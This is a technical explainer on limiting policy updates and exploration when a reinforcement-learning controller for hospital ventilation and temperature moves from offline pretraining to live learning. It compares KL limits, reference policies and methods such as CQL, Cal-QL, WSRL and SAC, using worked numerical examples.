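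Recent work on clipping mostly concerns language models, where each action is the next token. A limit on the probability ratio treats rare and common actions very differently. An action that rises from 0.1% to 0.13% exceeds the limit, although behaviour hardly changes, while one that falls from 90% to 73% stays within it. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each sample's change by the action's old probability. With a KL-based limit, this scored up to 50% higher in mathematics and 14% higher in coding than GRPO, the standard PPO variant for language models. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows larger changes for correct answers to questions that the model usually gets wrong, and also reports better results.

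Both methods let the probability of rare but useful outputs increase more, which helps a language model solve new problems. A hospital may need some actions to stay rare, so these gains don't justify loosening its limits on policy updates.

### Methods that enforce the limit

Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization*, present FixPO, which combines PPO's low-compute gradient steps with a strict check on KL divergence. FixPO first optimises a KL-penalised objective, adjusting the penalty weight β after every gradient step rather than once per update, and aiming for about a third of the allowed KL to leave a margin. After each pass through the data, a "fixup" phase checks the KL divergence in every recorded state. If any state is over the limit, FixPO takes a step that only reduces KL and repeats the check until all states pass.

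On a simulated walking robot, the fixup phase added 5 to 10 gradient steps to the 160 ordinary ones. Without the margin, it often needed more than 100 extra steps, and returns were lower. FixPO performed about equally well with limits on KL(new, old) from 0.1 to 0.5. The update in the ventilation example has a KL(new, old) of 0.89, so any limit in that range would have ruled it out.

When Zentner and colleagues removed the fixup phase, average returns rose on most tasks, but some runs did badly because the penalty alone didn't reliably keep the policy within the limit. Removing the phase might still be better in a simulator, where researchers can discard bad runs. A hospital has only one run, so keeping the fixup phase is worth a small loss in average return.

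FixPO has two gaps that matter after deployment. The fixup phase usually ends quickly, but Zentner and colleagues can't guarantee that it will end, so a live controller would need a deadline after which it kept the old policy. The check also covers only recorded states. If a ward had stayed cool all day, the check would not detect a change in how the controller treats a warm ward.

The size of the limit matters too. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) trained policies that produce an action by gradually refining random noise, and limited each update with an automatically adjusted penalty. Across two groups of simulated robot tasks, removing the limit significantly reduced performance, while a tight limit of 0.01 slowed learning.

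### Average and worst-state limits

A limit of 0.01 on the average KL allows a KL of 1 in a state that accounts for 1% of decisions, where the probability of relaxing the setpoint could rise from 10% to 76%. For a Gaussian setpoint with a sigma of 0.5 °C, a KL of 1 is a 0.7 °C shift in the mean. In a state that accounts for one decision in 1,000, the KL could be 10, which is a shift of 2.2 °C.

In a building, rare states include heatwaves and chiller failures, when mistakes do the most harm. At 300 decisions a day, a one-in-1,000 state appears in the data on only about one day in four. On the other days, neither an average limit nor a worst-state limit would detect a policy change in that state. Engineers can partly solve this by adding stored states, such as readings from past heatwaves, to every check. Calculating KL requires only the two policies' action probabilities in a state, so engineers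 can run these checks before another heatwave occurs.

Zentner and colleagues compared worst-state and average limits on three simulated robot tasks. The average limit gave similar returns once they had tuned it separately for each task, but its results depended more on the exact value. This favours a worst-state limit in a building, where engineers can't run many trials to find the right setting. But a strict limit can block useful learning. When Zentner and colleagues trained one policy on several tasks at once, enforcing the limit across all of them prevented the policy from making progress on more than one at a time.

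### How small updates add up

TRPO, PPO and FixPO all measure each change from the policy just before the update, so the total distance can still grow.

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed sigma, the total KL depends on the directions of the updates. Suppose each update moves the mean by a distance d, which gives a KL of d²/2σ² = 0.01. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 100d, so the total KL is 100² × 0.01 = 100. If each update is at right angles to all the others, for example because each changes a different setting, the squared distances add up and the total KL is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Updates in random directions also give a total KL of 1 on average.

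Real updates are likely to combine a consistent trend with random noise. Suppose a common direction accounts for 10% of each update's KL and independent noise for the rest. After n updates, the expected total is

0.01 × (0.1n² + 0.9n)

This is about 11 after 100 updates and 137 after a year of nightly updates. Noise contributes only about 3 of that 137, so even a weak trend eventually dominates.

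A steady trend in the policy can be useful, if the controller is adapting to an ageing chiller, or harmful, if the critic makes the same mistake every night. A per-update limit applies equally to both. Making the limit 100 times smaller doesn't solve the problem, because a policy moving steadily in one direction still travels the same distance in only ten times as many updates.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

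To control the total, a designer can penalise distance from a reference policy that does not change with every update. In a given state, the learner then maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference, and Q(a) is the action value, the expected return after action a. The coefficient β sets how many points of return the learner must gain to justify one unit of KL. The solution is

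π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it:

Q(a) = β ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + β ln Z

Substituting this for Q(a) in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Jia and colleagues derive the same formula with calculus, using the previous policy as the reference.

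In the ward, the reference policy relaxes the setpoint 10% of the time, and the action values are 52 for relaxing and 50 for holding. The solution multiplies the odds of relaxing by exp(2/β).

| β | Probability of relaxing | KL(new, reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1.58 |

If the penalty applies at every step, Q must also subtract the penalties that the controller expects to incur later.

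An action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its estimated value. But neural-network policies usually give every action at least a small probability, and the exponential of the estimated value can be large enough to make a rare action likely. Suppose the reference shuts off the ventilation 0.1% of the time, and the critic wrongly scores that action 10 points higher than holding. With β at 1, the new policy shuts off the ventilation 96% of the time. An error in the reward has the same effect, so β has to be large compared with the errors that engineers expect, and actions that must never happen need a separate block.

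### Fixed, reset and moving references

A fixed reference policy limits how far the policy can move in total, regardless of the number of updates. For example, if a Gaussian policy chooses a temperature setpoint a and the action value rises by k points per degree, multiplying the reference by exp(ka/β) moves its mean by kσ²/β and leaves σ unchanged. With k = 2, σ = 0.5 °C and β = 1, the mean moves by 0.5 °C. Further updates leave it there unless the critic's estimates change.

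A per-update limit generally affects how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up. Thilges and colleagues prove that their limit leaves the final solution of each policy-improvement problem unchanged. This is desirable when the critic is accurate, but if the critic is wrong, the limit only slows the change towards a bad policy.

Some designs replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. If the action values stay the same and the policy settles before each reset, every period multiplies the probabilities by exp(Q/β) again. After K periods, the result is

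π_ref(a) exp(KQ(a)/β) / Z

which is the same as using the original reference with β divided by K. In the ward, a β of 2 raises the probability of relaxing to 23% in the first period, 45% in the second and 86% by the fourth. TRPO and PPO are the extreme case, because they start from a new reference at every update.

A slowly moving reference shifts a small fraction of the way towards the current policy after each update, as in PROTO, a method for moving from recorded data to live updating. This limits how fast the policy can drift, but not how far in total. In the setpoint example, the policy stays 0.5 °C ahead of the reference, so a reference that closes 1% of that gap each night moves by 0.005 °C a night.

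The table compares a year of nightly updates, assuming that the critic always favours a warmer setpoint by the same 2 points per degree.

| Limit | Shift in mean setpoint after a year | KL from the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0.5 °C | 0.5 |
| Reference moves 1% of the gap each night | 2.3 °C | 10.8 |
| Reference reset monthly | 6 °C | 72 |
| Per-update KL budget of 0.01 only | up to 25.8 °C | up to 1,332 |

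The table shows the effect of an uncorrected error in the critic, since an accurate critic would stop rating warmer settings higher long before the wards reached the larger figures. A fixed reference limits that effect best, although it can go out of date.

For a hospital, the safest compromise is to keep the reference policy fixed between reviews and replace it only with a policy that staff have validated. Matsushima and colleagues recommend validating each policy before it goes live. An automatic monthly reset skips that check and can make a month of harmful drift the new baseline. Staff should also keep the original policy and calculate the KL divergence from it at every review, because several approved resets can still add up to a large change.

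## Why does a well-pretrained policy often get worse when live learning begins?

A hospital's first reference policy would usually come from *offline pretraining*, in which a controller learns from recorded data before it controls anything. The controller starts out competent, but its performance often falls soon after live updating begins. Much of this drop comes from the critic's value estimates, which are reliable only in situations that the records cover. The critic can draw the controller towards bad actions by overestimating them, or by underestimating the good actions it already takes so that poor new ones look better.

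### The safety case for offline pretraining

A controller that starts from scratch has to overheat some wards to learn to avoid overheating. Pretraining lets a controller learn this from logs of wards that overheated in the past, so its early policies, which are just as bad, are never used to operate the valves.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) compared learning with and without pretraining on 11 simulated tasks, such as guiding a four-legged robot through a maze. It measured how far performance fell short of the best possible during live updating, on a scale from 0 (no shortfall) to 1. The shortfall was 0.96 for SAC trained from scratch and 0.86 for SAC that could train on the recorded data but had no pretraining. For two pretrained methods, CQL and IQL, it was 0.41 and 0.38.

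*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap on a physical robot arm fitting a block into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before any live updating. A method that started from scratch, with the same 17,000 recorded steps in its training data, succeeded in none of 20 after 50 minutes of live learning. A policy that fails 7 times in 20 would still be unacceptable in a hospital, so staff have to check a pretrained policy before they rely on it.

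### How offline methods avoid trusting unrecorded actions

A critic learns by *bootstrapping*, which means that it updates its estimate for one step using its own estimate for the next. The target for an action is

reward + γ × estimated value of the next action

Suppose a ward's records include holding the setpoint, worth 50, and relaxing it, worth 52, but never shutting off the ventilation. The critic, a neural network, still produces a value for shutting it off, which could be 80. If the critic assumes that the controller will take the highest-rated action next, the target for the previous step is, after discounting, about 79 plus the reward, when it should be about 51 plus the reward. Further updates carry the error back to earlier steps. A live controller would eventually try the action and learn its true value, but recorded data can't correct the mistake.

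*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) deals with this by adding a penalty to the critic's usual training error:

α × [average value of the policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions]

This lowers the values of actions that the policy takes more often than the records do. For a critic that stores each value in a table, setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

Q(a) = target − α × [policy's probability of a / recorded frequency of a − 1]

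If relaxing makes up 10% of the records, the policy relaxes 40% of the time and α is 5, CQL lowers the value of relaxing from 52 to 37 and raises the value of holding slightly, to 51.7. The policy then moves back towards holding. For an action with no records, nothing offsets the penalty, so its value keeps falling as long as the policy might take it. But CQL also undervalues the policy as a whole. In this example, the policy's estimated average value drops from 50.8 to 45.8 in a single round of updates.

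*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) fits a value V for each state using only recorded actions. It weights the squared error by κ when an action's value is above V and by 1 − κ when it is below. With κ at 0.9, V settles near the values of the better recorded actions. In the ward, V is 51, while the plain average is 50.2. IQL uses V in its targets and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage.

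IQL's values depend on how often each action appears in the records, a weakness that *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out. If relaxing made up only 1% of the recorded actions, V would be 50.2, and IQL would almost ignore the better action.

The policy in InAC depends on whether an action appears in the records, but not how often. It gives unrecorded actions a probability of zero and makes the probability of each recorded action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a smaller τ favours the best action more strongly. With τ at 1, the controller relaxes 88% of the time, whether relaxing makes up 10% or 1% of the records. With a KL penalty of the same strength towards the recorded policy, it would relax 45% and 7% of the time, respectively.

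InAC can therefore improve on mediocre records, but it may rely on a value estimated from very few examples. It cannot improve on the old controls if they always took the same action in a given state, as the rule-based controls in Luo and colleagues' buildings did.

### What happens in an unrecorded state

CQL, IQL and InAC guard against overvaluing unrecorded actions, but only in states that appear in the records. If the old controls always kept a ward between 20 and 24 °C, the critic's values for a ward at 28 °C depend only on how the network extrapolates.

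Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger using a toy example with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The best action in s₀ is a₀, which the records cover well. Taking a₁ instead leads to s₁, which is missing from the records. The network's initial value for a₁ in s₁ happened to be high, and pretraining never changed it.

To see how this error spreads, suppose a₀ earns a return of 50, and taking a₁ in both states earns 20. The critic initially values a₁ at 40 in s₀ and 80 in s₁, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. For simplicity, there is no discounting and all reward comes at the end.

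| Run | Action in s₀ | Return | New value of a₁ in s₀ | New value of a₁ in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁, as exploration | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | a₁, rated best | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | a₁, rated best | 20 | 45 | 27.5 |
| 4 | a₀, rated best | 50 | 45 | 27.5 |

In the first run, bootstrapping from the false value of 80 raises the estimated value of a₁ in s₀ to 60, above the 50 for a₀. The controller then chooses a₁ because it looks better, until further updates correct the error. A single exploratory action leads to two more bad runs, and the return falls by 60%. The fall can last longer with a neural network, because raising one estimate also raises the estimates for similar states.

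Wang and colleagues also looked for overvalued actions in recorded states. They saved the pretrained critic, let SAC update the policy 10,000 times, and used the saved critic to compare the new policy's actions with the original ones in 1,000 recorded states. SAC had shifted the policy towards actions that the saved critic rated highly but InAC had avoided, which suggests that those actions were missing from the records. The policy generally did not shift this way when InAC continued to update it. SAC has no rule against unrecorded actions, so switching from InAC to SAC removes that protection even in recorded states.

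### When pretrained values are too low

A critic that rated every action too low by the same amount would do no harm, because the policy depends only on which actions rate highest. But live data correct the ratings only of actions the controller tries, which can change which action rates highest.

Suppose holding the setpoint is worth 50, but CQL's penalty has pushed the estimate down to 10. The controller tries a poor action that earns 20, and the critic updates that action's value towards 20. The poor action now looks better than holding, so the policy shifts towards it. Nakamoto and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object. CQL's success rate fell when live updating began, then recovered while its values rose to the correct scale.

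Their method, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), changes one term of the CQL penalty. It replaces the value of each of the policy's actions with

max(Q, V_ref)

where V_ref is the return that the old controller earned from that state, usually calculated from the records. Once a value falls to V_ref, the penalty stops pushing it down. If the old controller earned 45 in the example, holding keeps a value of about 45, and an action worth 20 no longer looks better. But an action worth 47 still does, so calibration mainly protects against actions worse than the old controller's.

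On the 11 tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during live updating, compared with 42 to 71 for CQL and 50 to 69 for IQL. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Calibration helped most with narrow records, such as those from a scripted controller that always steered a robot between the same two points. With those records, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With more varied records, the two did about equally well. A hospital's records would probably be narrow, since its old controls follow fixed rules.

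Making the critic more pessimistic isn't a reliable fix for overestimation either. A common approach is to train several critics and use the lowest estimate. Wang and colleagues tried this with up to 10 critics on three simulated robots. With 10 critics, two of the robots quickly got worse and did not return to their starting level within 700,000 steps. With two critics, performance also fell sharply at first but recovered and ended higher. Live updating went best when the critic's estimates were close to the true return, and both overestimates and underestimates did harm.

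### The shift from recorded to live data

On its first live day, a hospital controller would add about 300 samples to perhaps 54,000 from six months of records. A random training batch of 256 would then contain only one or two live samples, so the critic would learn slowly about the situations the controller now faces. If engineers discarded the records, the critic would have to learn everything from a single day of data.

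*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes a compromise in which a second network estimates how closely each sample resembles live data, and training draws more often on recorded samples that resemble it more than average. During a heatwave, for example, the critic would train more on past hot days, which can help only if the records contain such days.

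Later tests provide only indirect evidence on this method. Wang and colleagues gave SAC all the recorded data at the start of live updating, and its performance still fell sharply, so keeping the data is not enough to prevent the drop. They did not test whether weighting the data would have helped.

Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when the recorded data is no longer available. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell almost to zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's also fell, but returned to roughly its starting level. When each batch contained less recorded data, the critic became less accurate on recorded situations, although it still fitted the live data well.

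One explanation for the drop in performance is a "downward spiral". Once live, the policy soon reaches states and actions missing from its pretraining data, and a conservative critic gives these very low values. Bootstrapping then spreads the low values to the actions the policy is taking. By the time the critic recovers, the policy has often lost what it learned in pretraining.

One solution, warm-start RL (WSRL), begins with 5,000 live steps in which the pretrained policy stays frozen. Training then uses the data from these steps and all later live data, without the old records or the conservative penalty. On the physical robot arm, 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of live updating raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20.

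The warm-up adds little risk, because the controller only runs a policy that staff have already accepted. At 300 samples a day, it would take a hospital about 17 days. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that performance still falls at first in their simulations. For their robot experiments, they report only the success rates before and after live learning, so the results don't show whether the robot failed more often in between.

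### What later tests found

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs of each. Every method began with 5,000 warm-up steps and then trained only on live data. The table shows average success rates and the largest drop from the starting rate within the first 100,000 steps.

| Method | Success at the start | Largest early drop, in points | Success after 400,000 steps |
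|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 41.3% | 38.5 | 61.7% |
| IQL | 27.8% | 23.7 | 18.5% |
| Cal-QL | 44.3% | 34.5 | 69.2% |
| WSRL | 45.0% | 36.7 | 84.2% |
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% |

WSRL learned well in the long run, but on average it first lost about four-fifths of its initial success rate. Longer warm-ups did not reliably prevent this. Cal-QL did little better in the early stage, but it is designed to keep training on the records, so its results without them show its dependence on the records more than its normal performance. Cho and colleagues also found that removing the records from CQL's live training often caused a sharp early drop in performance. A hospital's records are small enough to keep, so it has little reason to risk training without them.

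ANCHOR penalises the policy for moving away from its pretrained version and gradually removes the penalty. Its smaller drop in performance suggests that changes to the policy need to be limited as well as changes to the critic. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues penalised only changes to the critic, which then changed more slowly, but performance still collapsed. The comparison somewhat favours ANCHOR because Cho and colleagues chose its best settings for each task from 18 combinations, but used existing settings for most of the other methods. On a door-opening task, every method's success rate, including ANCHOR's, reached zero at some point.

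*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way the policy can cause the collapse. Many offline methods train a network to imitate recorded actions so the policy stays close to them. If this training continues after the records are gone, the network imitates the controller's own recent actions and loses the variety it learned from the records. On a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 85% when imitation stopped as soon as live updating began, and 40% when it continued throughout.

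A warm-up of 25,000 steps prevented a complete collapse when imitation continued, but stopping imitation still worked better. Stopping imitation did not help when the policy was a simple Gaussian, as setpoint policies often are. ANCHOR's policy is also Gaussian, but ANCHOR continues to penalize differences between the policy and a frozen copy. A hospital with this type of policy would therefore need a method that explicitly ties it to the pretrained version.

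Other researchers replace or repair the critic. According to *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025), an untrained critic quickly ruins a good policy, but a critic trained on live data leads to faster improvement than one trained on records. Its method, PORL, therefore trains a new critic on live data before updating the policy. When Cho and colleagues tested their own implementation of PORL, it lost 47.3 of its initial 48.8 points before recovering. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead proposes training the new critic briefly on the records, to avoid the bias that long pretraining causes.

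A repair can also make a policy worse before live updating begins. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) re-estimates the critic's values and then aligns them with the policy. The adjusted policy usually scored about as well as the original or better, but in one version a simulated running robot's score fell from 92 to 79. A hospital would therefore have to validate the adjusted policy as if it were new.

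### Larger falls from better starting policies

Wang and colleagues looked more closely at the early drop in performance using three simulated robots: a runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper (Hopper) and a two-legged walker (Walker2d). They pretrained policies on three public datasets: one from near-optimal controllers (Expert), one from mediocre controllers (Medium), and a mixture of the two (Medium-Expert). They ran each experiment 15 times with different random seeds.

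First, they took near-optimal policies and tested four ways of updating them on two of the robots:

- SAC, after pretraining with InAC.
- Policy Expansion (PEX), which keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and chooses between its actions and those of a second, learning policy.
- PROTO, which penalises KL divergence from a slowly moving reference.
- SAC after pretraining with an ensemble of 10 CQL critics.

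Every method's performance dropped on at least one robot. PEX's dropped even though it keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, because it uses the critic's estimates to choose between that copy and the policy still being trained. If the critic overrates a bad action, PEX can choose it over a better one.

They then varied the quality of the records, using InAC for pretraining and SAC for live updating. With the runner, better starting policies lost more performance. With the hopper and the walker, all the policies dropped to nearly random performance before recovering. This pattern arises partly because a better policy has more performance to lose. It still matters for a hospital, whose existing controls already keep patients comfortable. SAC eventually did better than it would have from scratch, but that does not make up for the harm done during the drop.

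A bad critic may not be the only cause. Wang and colleagues blended each near-optimal starting policy with the final policy that SAC reached, in different proportions. A blend of 70% of one and 30% of the other scored almost as low as a random policy, and performance approached the best level only when SAC's final policy made up more than about 80% of the blend. So there can be bad policies between two good ones. A smaller KL budget would not help a controller that followed this direct path, and could keep it among the bad policies for longer. There may be safer routes, but Wang and colleagues did not look for them in these experiments.

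Finally, they continued live updating with three offline algorithms: InAC, IQL and AWAC, which also favours recorded actions with high estimated advantages. All three largely prevented the fall in performance, although IQL was less reliable. InAC best balanced stability and improvement. But all three learned slowly, and SAC ended well ahead of them on some tasks.

IQL's result differs sharply from its collapse in Zhou and colleagues' kitchen task, probably in part because Wang and colleagues kept the recorded data in training. Their walking and running robots also did not have to complete a sequence of separate jobs. A hospital that wants to avoid an early drop in performance should therefore start with a method like InAC and keep its recorded data in training, even though savings will come more slowly.

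### What pretraining protects in a hospital

Pretraining protects patients from a controller's earliest mistakes as long as the policy stays frozen and conditions resemble the records. It does not guarantee that the first live update will improve the policy, because the critic that guides the update may be wrong about any state or action missing from the records.

Staff can test part of the critic before allowing that update. During a 17-day warm-up, they can compare its predictions with the returns the frozen policy actually gets. If it predicts 80 and the actual return is 50, they should correct the critic before it changes the policy. A prediction of 10 would be just as serious, because it could make poor new actions look better than the current ones.

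Like a KL check on recorded states, this test misses any state the frozen policy never visits. Logs from past heatwaves and equipment failures can cover some of these states, so engineers should include them in pretraining even though the old controls performed badly on those days. For states that no log covers, the hospital has to limit what the controller may try.

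## Should a policy explore heavily when it first goes live?

A competent pretrained policy should usually explore only a little in its first days live. Exploration tries actions missing from the records, where the critic is least reliable, and in a hospital mistakes can harm patients. But a controller that never explores can't learn whether an untried action is better. Engineers can keep early exploration small by anchoring the policy to its pretrained version, handing over control gradually, or limiting how much return may be lost to exploration.

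### The argument against heavy early exploration

In *epsilon-greedy* exploration, a common method, the controller takes a random action with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. A hospital controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. With epsilon at 5%, about 14 of them are random.

One argument against exploring heavily at launch is that the critic's estimates are least reliable outside the recorded data. A pretrained policy stays near recorded states because it mostly repeats recorded actions, but random actions take it away from those states. In Wang and colleagues' toy example, one exploratory action led to two more bad runs before the critic's error was corrected.

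The damage can also outlast the action. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that exploration can lead to states where performance is hard to recover, even after a switch back to the trusted policy. When 5% of actions are random, one random action directly follows another about five times a week. In the ward where relaxing the setpoint once gains 1 point, relaxing it again immediately afterwards loses 20. If every random action there relaxes the setpoint, these actions appear to gain 14.4 points a day when judged one at a time, but they actually lose 0.7.

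A competent policy also has more performance to lose than an untrained one. These are all reasons to avoid heavy exploration, but waiting doesn't necessarily make exploration safe. During a warm-up with a frozen policy, the critic learns almost nothing about actions the policy doesn't take. Waiting also delays any savings, and a discovery made in the first week is useful for longer than one made in the sixth month. Small, controlled experiments therefore seem better than either a long wait or 14 random actions a day.

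Random actions are also a poor way to find strategies that take several steps. Suppose that cooling a ward before a hot afternoon saves energy only if the controller lowers the setpoint six times in a row. Even if every random action lowered it, six random actions in a row would occur only about once in 600 years. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that, on a task built like a combination lock, the number of samples needed for epsilon-greedy exploration from scratch can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

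### How soft actor-critic works

Soft actor-critic (SAC), whose performance fell so sharply in Wang and colleagues' tests, makes exploration part of its objective. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe a policy that tries to earn a high return while acting as randomly as possible. They measure randomness by *entropy*:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

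Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A policy that relaxes the setpoint 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33, and one that relaxes it half the time has 0.69.

At each step, SAC adds τH(π) to the reward, where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The *temperature*, τ, sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward. For given action values Q, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). InAC uses the same rule but excludes unrecorded actions, which SAC does not.

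SAC stores all its past data and trains its critics on random batches of it. The target for a recorded action is

reward + γ × [lower of the two critics' values for the next action − τ ln(probability of that action)]

The next action comes from the current policy, so it may not appear in the data. SAC stabilizes the targets by computing them with slowly changing copies of the critics.

The two critics counter a bias towards overestimates. Learning moves the policy towards the actions rated highest, and some of these are rated highest only because of an error. Suppose an action is worth 50 and each critic is equally likely to rate it at 40 or 60. A single critic overrates it half the time. If the errors are independent, the lower of the two estimates is too high only a quarter of the time. Haarnoja and colleagues could train a simulated humanoid with one critic, but adding a second made learning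 significantly faster.

The policy then moves towards the one that the critics imply, by reducing

KL(new policy, exp(Q/τ)/Z)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Choosing the temperature τ by hand is hard because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues set a minimum for the policy's average entropy and let SAC adjust τ. SAC raises τ when the average entropy is below the minimum and lowers it when the average is above. Because the minimum applies to the average, the policy can still be nearly deterministic in some states.

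*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers often set the entropy target to minus the number of action dimensions. For one Gaussian setpoint on a scale from −1 to 1, that gives a sigma of about 0.09. If the scale represents 20 to 24 °C, sigma is 0.18 °C, and about 13 decisions a day fall more than 0.36 °C from the mean. This variation is modest, but if a pretrained policy has a smaller sigma, automatic tuning would raise the entropy temperature and make the policy more random in its first live days.

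### Is SAC conservative?

Taking the lower of two estimates is cautious, and the entropy bonus stops the policy from committing too early to one action. Both can stabilise learning. In Haarnoja and colleagues' simulations, SAC performed consistently across five runs of each task and outperformed the other methods on the hardest tasks. But similar results across runs don't rule out a sharp fall within each run. The learning curves also show how SAC performs when it takes its mean action, without the random variation that people in a building would experience.

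Standard SAC doesn't limit how far the policy moves from its previous version. The KL divergence it minimises compares the policy with one derived from the critics. If both critics overrate shutting off a ward's ventilation, the policy moves towards shutting it off, and a small learning rate only slows this. The second critic often can't correct the error in states missing from the data, because both critics learned from the same data.

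Reducing the randomness doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues replaced automatic temperature tuning with a fixed value, either the one from pretraining or 0.01, and neither reduced the fall in performance. This suggests that random actions are not the main cause of SAC's collapse. A lower temperature also makes the policy follow the critic more closely, which is harmful when the critic is wrong.

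SAC makes more sense when there is no good policy to protect. Haarnoja and colleagues used it to teach a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, without simulation or pretraining. Training took 160,000 steps, and a person had to reset the robot when it fell. The researchers acknowledge that too many falls would eventually damage it. A hospital controller would need about 18 months to collect as much data, with patients in the building throughout.

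Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is more cautious than SAC because it penalizes unrecorded actions. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the policy update and basic critic update are the same as SAC's, so switching from CQL to SAC on the first live day removes only that penalty.

The penalty keeps CQL's policy closer to recorded practice. Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, trained policies on recorded treatment data for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. CQL's policy was closer to the physicians' decisions than one from ordinary deep Q-learning. This does not show that patients would do better under CQL.

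### Replacing the uniform policy with the pretrained one

SAC's entropy bonus is a KL penalty in another form. If there are n actions, a uniformly random policy gives each one a probability of 1/n. The KL divergence from that policy is

KL(π, uniform) = Σ π(a) ln[nπ(a)] = ln n − H(π)

A penalty of τ × KL(π, uniform) therefore has the same effect as a bonus of τH(π), apart from the constant τ ln n, which doesn't change which policy is best for a controller that runs continuously. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses the same identity. SAC is thus anchored to a reference policy that acts at random.

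*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) questions whether a uniform policy is a sensible reference, especially with many possible actions. For a hospital, the pretrained policy is a better choice. The general solution for a reference policy then makes each action's probability proportional to its pretrained probability times exp(Q/τ). The table gives the probability of relaxing the setpoint under each reference when relaxing is worth 52 and holding is worth 50.

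| Temperature | Uniform reference (SAC) | Pretrained reference (relaxes 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 86% |
| 1 | 88% | 45% |
| 2 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 55% | 12% |

A higher temperature pulls the policy more strongly towards the reference. With SAC, this makes the controller more random, while with the pretrained reference it makes the controller behave more like the policy that staff have already accepted.

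The difference matters most when the critic's estimates are uncertain. Hussing and colleagues raise the temperature in states where the two critics' estimates differ. They prove that if two runs' estimates of an action's value differ by at most D, a shared temperature of at least D/κ keeps the KL divergence between their policies below 2κ. On 18 simulated tasks, their method reduced the divergence between separately trained policies by a factor of about 100, but slowed learning somewhat. They warn that simply raising the temperature can make the critic's errors worse, because the policy tries more actions that the data don't cover.

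Their experiments use SAC's uniform reference, but the proof also works with a pretrained one because the reference probabilities cancel. Suppose the critics' value estimates are 50 for holding, 52 for relaxing and 60 for shutting off the ventilation, and differ by up to 10 points for shutting it off. With κ at 0.5, the policy's temperature is 20. Under the uniform reference, the controller shuts off the ventilation 44% of the time. If the pretrained policy shuts it off 0.1% of the time, the conservative variant, which uses that policy as its reference, does so 0.16% of the time.

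A pretrained reference policy also determines where the controller explores. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) explains that the KL penalty discourages exploration where the reference puts nearly all its probability on one action and allows more where the probability is spread across several. This helps if the spread reflects real freedom to vary a setpoint. But if the old controls followed a fixed rule, the reference may put nearly all its probability on a mediocre action. In states missing from the recorded data, the spread may be meaningless.

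### Handing over control gradually

Another way to limit exploration is to let the new policy control only part of each episode. In Jump-Start, a method from Uchendu and colleagues, a fixed *guide policy* acts for the first h steps and an *exploration policy* acts for the rest. At first, the guide policy controls almost the whole episode. When the combined policy performs well enough, h is reduced, so the exploration policy takes over earlier. The guide policy can be a pretrained network or a set of hand-written rules.

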